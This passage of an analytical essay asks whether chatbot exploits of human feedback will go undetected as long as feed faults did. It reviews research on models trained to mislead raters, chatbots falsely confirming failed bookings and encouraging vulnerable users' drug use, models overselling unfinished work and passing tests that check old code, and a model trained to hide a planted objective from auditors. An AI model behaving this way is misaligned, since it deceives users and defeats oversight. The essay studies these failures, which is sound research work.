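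The history of GPT-4o supports part of Stewart's argument. OpenAI began to fix the extreme version three days after its rollout started, but the milder flattery lasted much longer. GPT-4o first appeared in May 2024, so if it was sycophantic from the start, OpenAI took fifteen months to replace it as the default and twenty-one to remove it from ChatGPT. Perez and colleagues had already shown sycophancy in earlier language models in 2022.

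But many people could see the milder flattery and work around it, so it was never hidden in Wentworth's sense. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke wrote at the time of the April update that people had been making fun of the flattery for months. He had already advised users to pretend that somebody else had written their work, to get more honest feedback from the model. The flattery lasted because those who noticed it could tolerate it and many others enjoyed it, while daily use went up.

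Evidence of more skilful flattery is weaker. In a later post, Goedecke described newer models that offer superficial criticism, which lets users feel that they welcome rigorous debate. When he followed a model's advice to reorder the steps of an argument and showed it the result in a new conversation, it sometimes advised him to change them back. This may be flattery disguised as criticism, or the model's assessments of the order may be inconsistent and it may suggest a change because he asked for one. Researchers have since tested whether training can teach models to mislead their raters.

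There is better evidence that ordinary sycophancy persists where nobody can easily check the answer. Anthropic's study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance, which Willison quoted in May 2026, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, though the company was measuring its own model. Someone told only that her partner is entirely to blame has no correct answer to compare that with, and she is less likely to post a screenshot than someone who asked about a soggy cereal café.

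## Can a language model exploit its raters without their noticing?

ChatGPT's flattery was easy to mock in April 2025, partly because a soggy cereal café was obviously a bad business idea. Raters have more trouble spotting a wrong answer when checking it takes real work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training a model for approval would make it better at convincing raters that wrong answers are right.

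The study separates three scores: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and what the reward model gives it. RLHF directly raises only the last. A developer who reads a few answers will see that they are bad if a trick works only on the reward model, but may think the model has improved if the trick also works on people.

### Raters with a few minutes to decide

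In the reading test, a small language model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming test, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers paid people more for correct judgments and didn't tell them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

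For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that people usually wrote two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
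|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

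The raters hadn't become careless. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests afterward. More than 70% of the raters in each reading experiment, and 90% in programming, made more errors after the model's training, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

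Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, it kept to one line of argument, and the statistics it invented looked relevant. Its programs became more tangled, with fewer separate functions. People found them hard to follow and relied on running a few tests, which the programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the program from before training passed 58.3%. Judges had mistaken the simulated robot hand's behavior for success in much the same way, because it looked right from where they were watching.

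### The stories that the model never saw

The reading result is weaker than it appears from these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the experiment and noticed that their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to the training code, which cut each story off after a few hundred words. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story.

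During training, then, the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so the best the model could do was make a persuasive guess.

Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with whole stories. This required a newer model that could handle longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

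Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the restrictions were deliberate, because real raters can't check everything either. It is reasonable to study that limit, but as Chandna and colleagues point out, the original paper doesn't mention the restrictions and presents its training as standard practice.

The rerun had no human judges, and it leaves intact an important part of the original finding, which is that raters who had the passage still accepted more wrong answers after the model's training. It does cast doubt on how often ordinary RLHF produces a model that persuades raters to accept wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues' result suggests that a model with a fair chance of being right will learn to be right, because that is the easier way to win approval. Persuasion becomes the better strategy when the model can't do the task. Developers don't normally withhold the passage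 from a model, but they do give models tasks that are still beyond them.

The programming result has had less scrutiny, and Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that test. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Most of the descriptions were complete, so missing text is a less convincing explanation for this result.

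Wen and colleagues also missed a fault in their own work. Chandna and colleagues found that the starting model in the reading test, before any RLHF, answered B 88.5% of the time, and that Wen and colleagues hadn't known this. Counting the letters would have revealed it. Wen and colleagues had warned that developers, including themselves, can easily overlook a misleading model.

### A chatbot that treated 2% of users differently

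A model trained on users' ratings can learn to treat different people differently, because a user may have just told it about a divorce or a drug problem. Paid raters usually reveal little about themselves.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to play the users and supply the ratings. (Micah Carroll also worked on the critique of Wen's study.) In each round, the chatbot talked to these simulated users, and the researchers trained it towards the conversations with the best ratings and away from those with the worst. They began with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that already behaved well in nearly all their tests, but it developed harmful habits within a few rounds.

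In one setting, the chatbot had to make a booking with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. A real customer would find out it hadn't when they arrived at the restaurant, after their positive rating had been added to the training data.

In another setting, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful. Williams and colleagues give the example of a chef who had stayed off heroin since an overdose and was nervous about a food critic's visit. The trained chatbot told him that a small hit was a great idea.

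At first, every simulated user in this setting rewarded such encouragement. Because that seemed unrealistic, the researchers reduced the share who did, describing these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. When only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the chatbot still learned to give it to them, while behaving properly with the vast majority of the others. The result held when the descriptions omitted the word "gullible", so the chatbot didn't need that cue.

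Standard tests were poor at detecting this. The researchers ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, and the scores often didn't change even when every user had rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of users had, the trained model scored the same as the original. The test questions didn't indicate what kind of user was asking, so they didn't trigger the behaviour the model had learned for the 2%.

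The researchers then tried to fix the problem by mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the test scores, so a developer relying on the tests would have thought the fix had worked. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

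This supports Wentworth's suspicion that repairs lead to subtler faults better than his own example does. After the filter blocked the easiest way to avoid a bad rating, the chatbot learned, without being told to, to avoid one by discouraging bookings, which the filter let through.

But Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and they wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward it. They call one setting unrealistic because users who followed bad advice, such as skipping a dose of medicine after an organ transplant, then had a good experience. The study shows that a model can learn to pick out a vulnerable minority when its members leave recognisable clues and reliably reward the wrong behaviour. Real vulnerable users may be less consistent, and many may never rate an answer.

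### How the average hides them

Suppose that 60% of the ratings for a chatbot are thumbs-up. A new version raises this to 95% among the 2% of users it exploits and changes nothing for anyone else. If both groups rate equally often, overall approval becomes

$$0.98\times60\%+0.02\times95\%=60.7\%$$

A company would need about 78,000 ratings of each version to detect such a small rise, by the rule of thumb for sample sizes given earlier. A popular chatbot can easily collect that many. But detecting the rise doesn't reveal the exploitation, because the total would be the same if every user had become very slightly happier.

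An analyst who looked at only the exploited users would need only a few dozen ratings of each version to see the jump from 60% to 95%. But she would first have to know which users to look at, and even then she would see only that they had become unusually fond of the product. She would have to read their conversations to learn why.

This problem is worse than the one that hid distressed users in OpenAI's A/B test. Those users were too few to change the average much, whereas the users affected here shift it in favour of approving the launch.

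### What real users reward

Real people reward at least the milder kinds of exploit. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every one of these posts, but eleven language models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

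They then ran two experiments on how such advice affects people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four of these quarrels and read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

People who got sycophantic advice were more convinced they were in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and one point in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the advice about 9% higher in both experiments, trusted the chatbot more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

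Participants don't seem to have noticed that the chatbot was sycophantic. In their written comments, they described it as objective or fair about as often as they did the other chatbot. Sycophancy also had similar effects on people with different personalities and levels of familiarity with AI. This is some evidence against relying on experienced users to spot the problem in personal advice, though presumably few participants were experts on how developers train chatbots.

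The second experiment may exaggerate the appeal of sycophancy. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified and morally unacceptable. They had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so the critical chatbot was probably unfair to some people, who had good reason to prefer the sycophantic one. A chatbot that weighed both sides would have been a better comparison. The preference for the sycophantic chatbot is still consistent with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that Chatbot Arena's visitors favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims.

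Both experiments also collected ratings right after the advice, so a positive rating would stay in the data even if a friendship ended three months later because nobody apologised.

Sharma, who had led the 2023 tests of sycophancy, later worked with McCain and others at Anthropic and elsewhere to look for similar problems in ordinary use (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it during one week of December 2025, looking for those that could give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgment with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. The researchers call this disempowerment potential.

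Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might for instance confirm someone's belief that the government was plotting against them, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Including moderate cases, the researchers found some disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

Among the conversations that users chose to rate in the same study, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than the baseline. A developer who trained on these ratings would risk reinforcing the disempowering behaviour. Even a reward model explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher.

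This is only a correlation, and people who ask about a break-up may rate answers differently from people who ask about code. Claude's classifications are also imperfect. More than 95% fell within one step of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale. Sharma and colleagues also suggest the ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to defer to the chatbot. Some of these users might still endorse the conversation a year later, in which case it didn't exploit them.

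Other users came to regret sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, and later told it things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, and that they had adopted a distorted view of reality in 0.048%. They think both figures are probably underestimates. Users have no particular reason to go back and tell the chatbot that they regret sending a message, and they won't report being misled about a plot if they still believe in it.

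### The overselling that one user caught

Shlegeris's own organisation, Redwood Research, has published some of the best evidence that people do notice. In April 2026, its *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described a researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, mostly on long and difficult tasks. The models often skipped the harder parts of a job and said they had finished. They played down problems in their work, and on very hard tasks they sometimes cheated without making this clear.

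In one case, the author asked a model to set up new computers. The script it ran reported errors, but the model said the job was done, and the author discovered the problem only when trying to use the machines. In another, the author asked for a program to be converted to a different way of running tasks. The model wrote new functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests all passed because they still tested the old code.

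The author, a regular user with no leaked documents or special access, found the fault obvious, blamed the way developers reward models on tasks that are hard to grade, and published the complaint. Shlegeris had predicted roughly this.

But the author often realized only afterwards how little the models had achieved, because the work had felt productive at the time. Using a second AI to review the work helped, but the reviewer often treated the first model's account of what it had done as accurate. Reviewers caught more cheating when the author specified exactly what kind to look for, which is difficult if nobody has seen that kind before.

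Redwood Research's account is one person's impression, mainly of one company's models on unusually demanding work. The author couldn't always tell whether a model was overselling its work or had misunderstood the task. Programs or other AI models, rather than human raters, may have rewarded the overselling, since they grade much of this kind of training. The account also leaves out any overselling the author never caught, just as a history of feeds leaves out any faults nobody found.

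The author's forecasts are close to Wentworth's argument. The author gives a 70% chance that developers will greatly reduce this behaviour on comparable tasks within a year, but thinks something similar will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and a quick check is little use.

### Who is likely to notice?

The Redwood author eventually had to use the computers, and that exposed the false report. Wen's raters never had to use the answers they rated, but more time might have exposed the errors almost as well. The correct answers in the reading test came from groups of three to five people who had read the passages with no time limit, so an ordinary careful reader could have found the errors. Programs are even easier to check, because a company can run a full set of tests instead of the two or three that a hurried person writes. On tasks like these, a developer who doubts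 the ratings can pay for better ones.

Better ratings of personal advice are much harder to get. An adviser with unlimited time still wouldn't know whether an apology would have saved a friendship, and the user never finds out what would have happened with different advice. Outside judges can help with clear cases, as the Reddit forum's verdicts did, but like the chatbot, they hear only one side of the quarrel.

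Targeting would also weaken the argument that a few informed users are enough to detect an exploit. On a chatbot with a hundred million users, an exploit that affects only 2% of them reaches two million people. If one in ten thousand could recognise it, 200 of those affected would. But the users in Williams and colleagues' simulation got the bad advice because they were easy to convince. If such people are a hundred times less likely than others to recognise the fault, only two of them will.

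The other informed users can't easily test for it either, because the chatbot would behave well with them. They would depend on someone in the 2% posting a conversation, and those people gave it a thumbs-up. A friend or relative might notice that something is wrong, but they would see the change in the person before the chat, like Wentworth's outsiders looking at somebody else's echo chamber.

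## Where does the comparison between feeds and chatbots hold, and where does it fail?

YouTube and Facebook took years to fix some of the faults in their feeds. Those delays are a reason to expect similar ones with chatbots only if chatbots share the causes. They share some, because companies have trained chatbots on engagement too. But anyone can test a chatbot by asking it questions, which nobody could do with a feed, and hardly anyone sees what a chatbot tells other people.

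### Who supplies the feedback

A feed learns mostly from people who are just using it, while a chatbot may learn from its users, from paid raters, or from programs and other models that grade its answers.

Paid raters should make it faster to detect exploited feedback in chatbots than in feeds, because a company that doubts the ratings can change the raters' instructions or pay for better ratings. Facebook couldn't ask millions of users to reconsider their angry reactions. But a developer whose chatbot's ratings are going up may see no reason to pay to have them checked.

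Automated graders make a fault easier to trace, because engineers can rerun a grader on any old answer and see what earned the high score. But a model can go through a great deal of training with these graders without anyone reading its answers, so the fault may take longer to notice.

A chatbot's end users are the closest match to a feed's audience. Relying on their feedback is likely to slow detection, because an exploit that wins their approval looks like an improvement, as it did in OpenAI's A/B test.

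### Chatbots trained on engagement

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, and it made engagement its explicit goal. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on past conversations to predict whether a user would keep talking after a reply or ask for a different one. The chatbot wrote four replies to each user message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself didn't change. This is close to how a feed works, where a scoring model also picks from a set of candidates.

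The method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In a 30-day test on new users, rewarding replies that kept people talking made conversations 24% longer and raised the share of users who were coming back at the end by 12%. Rewarding replies that people didn't ask to replace made conversations only 4% longer but raised that share by 25%. Combining the two signals made conversations 17% longer and raised the share by 30%.

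So the signal that produced the longest conversations was the worst of the three at bringing people back. Chai's usual test ran for about twelve hours and measured conversation length, so on its own it would have favoured that signal. None of these measures shows whether users were glad of the time they spent. Chai asked for star ratings on some replies, but 84% of the ratings were the maximum four stars, and reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by at most 10%.

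Meta went further and retrained the language model. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a message, and do so about once in a thousand messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these "love" reactions and used it alongside existing reward models for helpfulness and safety. They argued that raters who follow a company's guidelines may not want what ordinary users want. They tested three versions on the public, each on at least a million prompts.

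| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

(The helpfulness scores come from a reward model, not from the public test.)

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The model exploited this pattern by learning to end conversations. When one user typed gibberish, the version trained with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye, then said it again after each further message.

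Han and colleagues found this by reading the model's answers and reported visible exploitation only in the version with the highest weight. But the middle version accounted for more than half of the increase in goodbyes. It added about one goodbye for every 78 answers, which a user would hardly notice.

The other changes were harder to judge. The model became more cheerful, which many users may have liked, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request. Meta had chosen hearts partly because people who left them were more likely to be active one to two weeks after they first used the chatbot. That correlation can't show how people felt about the chatbot months later.

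Chai's signal would probably have discouraged the goodbyes, because a goodbye tends to end the conversation. It might have rewarded cliffhangers instead. The comparison with feeds holds well here. It suggests that detection would be slow, because both companies' metrics rose immediately and neither experiment could have detected a harm that takes a year to appear.

### Advertising and usage targets

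Chatbot subscribers pay the same whether they ask one question a week or chat all night, so longer use brings the company no extra subscription revenue. Advertising weakens this protection against chasing engagement, because each extra answer is another place to put an ad.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced in January that the company would test ads below ChatGPT's answers. It promised that ads would not influence the answers and that the company would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ads were earning money at a rate of a billion dollars a year by the end of August, and that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that the company extended ads to a total of 89 countries in October, and that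 more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. Only people on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan see the ads.

ChatGPT's ad system is a recommender. It chooses ads using the current conversation and, in some countries, the user's wider history with ChatGPT. In most campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. The system could therefore learn the same things about morbid curiosity that older ad engines did, even if ChatGPT's answers stay independent of the ads.

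A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argued that OpenAI's promise about time spent looked the hardest to keep. Nothing so far shows that OpenAI has broken it. But the promise is narrower than it may sound, because a company can ignore time spent and still reward return visits. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT circulated a goal of increasing daily users by 5%.

The evidence OpenAI offers that the ads do no harm also comes from the company itself. In March it found no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that people rarely dismissed the ads (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Those measures would pick up an annoying ad, but they would be much less likely to pick up a slight shift in ChatGPT's answers towards encouraging purchases. As more revenue comes to depend on heavy use, OpenAI will also have more to lose by acknowledging and fixing such a fault.

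### Anyone can ask a chatbot questions

Outside researchers needed the platform's data, or volunteers willing to install a browser extension, to study a feed. Chatbots are easier to test because anyone with an account can ask the same question a hundred times and change only what the user claims to believe. Perez and colleagues measured sycophancy in much this way in 2022, more than two years before ChatGPT's flattery was widely mocked. This ease of testing should help people notice problems much sooner. It did little to get sycophancy fixed, because OpenAI's release checks still included no such test in April 2025.

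A tester may still miss an exploit that affects only people unlike her, such as the 2% of users in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

Many chatbot answers are either right or wrong, whereas a feed item such as a friend's wedding photo seldom is. But a patient who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together may not notice a mistake that a pharmacist could spot immediately. Being able to check answers therefore helps experts who test chatbots more than it helps the people who rely on them.

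Critics have also been quicker this time because they remember social media. The Advisor Perspectives column compared OpenAI with Meta four days after OpenAI announced its plans for ads. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asked how users could trust a model trained to earn advertising revenue, and noted that language models are far more complex than social media feed algorithms. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, warned about the company's commercial incentives in the New York Times, according to the trade publication Communicate. By contrast, Facebook had been giving extra points for angry-face reactions for about four years before outsiders learned of it.

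People who remember Facebook will mostly look for faults like Facebook's, though. They may be ready to spot an advertisement disguised as advice and still miss a model that skips the hard part of a job. Their memories can also mislead them about causes. Many ChatGPT users assumed that its flattery was a deliberate plan to keep them engaged, an explanation they may have carried over from social media. So watchfulness probably does more to help people notice a fault sooner than to help them identify its cause sooner.

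### What audits can find

A developer can also search its own model for faults before anyone uses it. Anthropic tested how well this works by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues first trained a model on invented documents describing 52 odd biases in reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases. The model also acted on the other five, so it had learned a general habit of doing whatever the documents described as scoring well. Finally, they trained it to hide this habit when questioned.

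Four teams then investigated the model. They knew it might behave in worrying ways, but not how or why. To succeed, a team had to explain the cause and list more than 90% of the preferences.

| Team | What it used | Hours of work before the key discovery | Succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internal workings, training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model's internal workings, training data, questions to the model | 31 | Yes |
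| 3 | Training data, questions to the model | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Questions to the model | – (over 70 spent) | No |

The model's odd behaviour was often easy to see. When asked what wedding rings are made of, it mentioned that gold has the atomic number 79. Some teams noticed such numbers and searched them for coded messages. Teams could tell fairly easily that something was wrong, but had trouble finding the cause without the training data. The fourth team, which didn't have that data, never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Most outside critics of a chatbot have the same access as that team.

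Real audits may be harder for developers too. The three successful teams all found the invented documents, which made up only one in 10,000 items in the main set of training data but stated the secret outright. Thumbs-up ratings don't include an explanation that users like flattery. On the other hand, Marks and colleagues had trained their model to keep its secret, which a developer wouldn't normally do. Four teams of different sizes are too few to show how often audits succeed.

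Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same fault in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. They focused on black-box methods, which use only what a model writes. At first, another AI could get the model to confess by questioning it. After the model was trained to resist such questions, it almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew about the fault.

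An indirect method also failed in the replication. Marks and colleagues had given their model the start of a text about an assistant behaving strangely and let it write the rest. Of their completions, 11% revealed something important, but almost none did in the replication. Sheshadri and colleagues found one pattern of activity inside the model that appeared when it acted on the planted preferences. They did not run a new contest, so it is unclear whether people who didn't know the answer would have recognised what the pattern meant.

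Audits should therefore speed up detection for developers who have the training data and choose to look. These results are much less encouraging for people who can only talk to a finished model.

### Private answers, written for one person

When a Facebook post starts a fight, other people can see it. Publishers such as BuzzFeed's Jonah Peretti also watched the feed closely because their income depended on it. Chatbots have no real equivalent to these publishers, since no outsider's income depends on the quality of ChatGPT's marriage advice. Advertisers will watch ChatGPT closely, but for its effect on sales. A developer can search its users' conversations, but other people see only what users choose to post. People outside the company should therefore take longer to notice a problem and identify its cause.

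A feed can also show only what somebody has already made. If no video plays on a man's particular fear about his tap water, YouTube has none to recommend to him. A chatbot can write him a message that plays on that fear, using what he told it a minute ago.

Chatbots, unlike feeds, don't give outsiders a fixed item to examine. Guillaume Chaslot's website could list the videos that YouTube recommended, and anyone could watch them. If a chatbot gives a million people the same bad advice in different words, someone has to collect and classify the answers to see the pattern.

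But one model writes all of those answers, so a crude pattern will appear throughout them. People noticed the goodbyes at Meta partly because they used the same word. Writing a new answer for each user should therefore delay detection mainly for exploits that depend on who the user is.

### Models that don't stay long enough

Irvine and colleagues describe retention as difficult and expensive to measure, because the same group of people has to keep using the same chatbot throughout the test, which in their case lasted 30 days. Facebook took two years to discover that a feed with more low-quality posts was making people less active.

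Suppose a chatbot slowly makes people worse at settling quarrels, and the effect takes a year to show. If the company replaces the model every four months, an affected user will have had three models by then. Feeds changed constantly too, and it was just as hard to tell which change was responsible, but replacing a model can change everything at once about how the chatbot talks. A holdout group kept on the oldest model would also be stuck with an inferior product.

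Replacing models frequently delays tracing an exploit to its cause more than it delays noticing the exploit. It may also end an exploit before anyone discovers it, which is good for users but means the developer learns nothing from it. If the next model learns from the same kind of ratings, the exploit may well come back.

### What the historical record leaves out

Feeds would be weak evidence about chatbots even if the two worked in the same way. The best-documented cases come from YouTube and Facebook, which both sold advertising, measured success in similar ways and faced many of the same critics, so their troubles with clickbait are not really independent observations. Cases from medicine or finance might show quite different delays in detection.

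Outsiders also know most about faults that caused a scandal or gave an engineer a good story to tell. If someone at YouTube tried a change, saw that it filled the site with low-quality videos and dropped it that afternoon, no journalist would have heard of it. The record must be missing many of the shortest lags, which makes the companies look slower than they were.

It is missing the longest lags as well, since nobody has found those faults yet. To see how much this could matter, suppose that faults began at a steady rate over a period of $T$ years, and that each hidden fault has the same chance of coming to light in any month. If the true average lag is $m$ years, the average among the faults found by the end of the period is

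$$\frac{\int_0^T \ell\,(T-\ell)\,e^{-\ell/m}\,d\ell}{\int_0^T (T-\ell)\,e^{-\ell/m}\,d\ell}$$

The factor $T-\ell$ is there because a fault that takes $\ell$ years to find can be in the record only if it began in the first $T-\ell$ years. For the fifteen years from 2011 to 2026, this gives:

| True average lag | Share of faults found by 2026 | Average lag among those found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 87% | 1.7 years |
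| 10 years | 48% | 3.9 years |
| 30 years | 21% | 4.6 years |

If the true average time to detection were 30 years instead of 10, the average that a historian would calculate would rise by only about eight months. That calculated average could never exceed five years, however slow detection really was.

The known cases alone can't show whether feeds are full of undiscovered exploits. A historian would also calculate an average of about four years if every fault took exactly four years to find, and then the only faults missing would be those that began after 2022. To tell which is closer to the truth, we would need to know how many faults people failed to find. The researchers who ran Anthropic's auditing game could count the fourth team's result as a failure because they had planted the fault themselves. Nobody can count the missed faults in the feeds of the 2010s.

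The problem is worse for chatbots, which have had mass audiences for only about four years. If exploits took ten years on average to find in both feeds and chatbots, the ones found so far would have taken an average of nearly four years for feeds and about 15 months for chatbots. Chatbot exploits would seem to be found three times as fast, only because chatbots have a shorter record.
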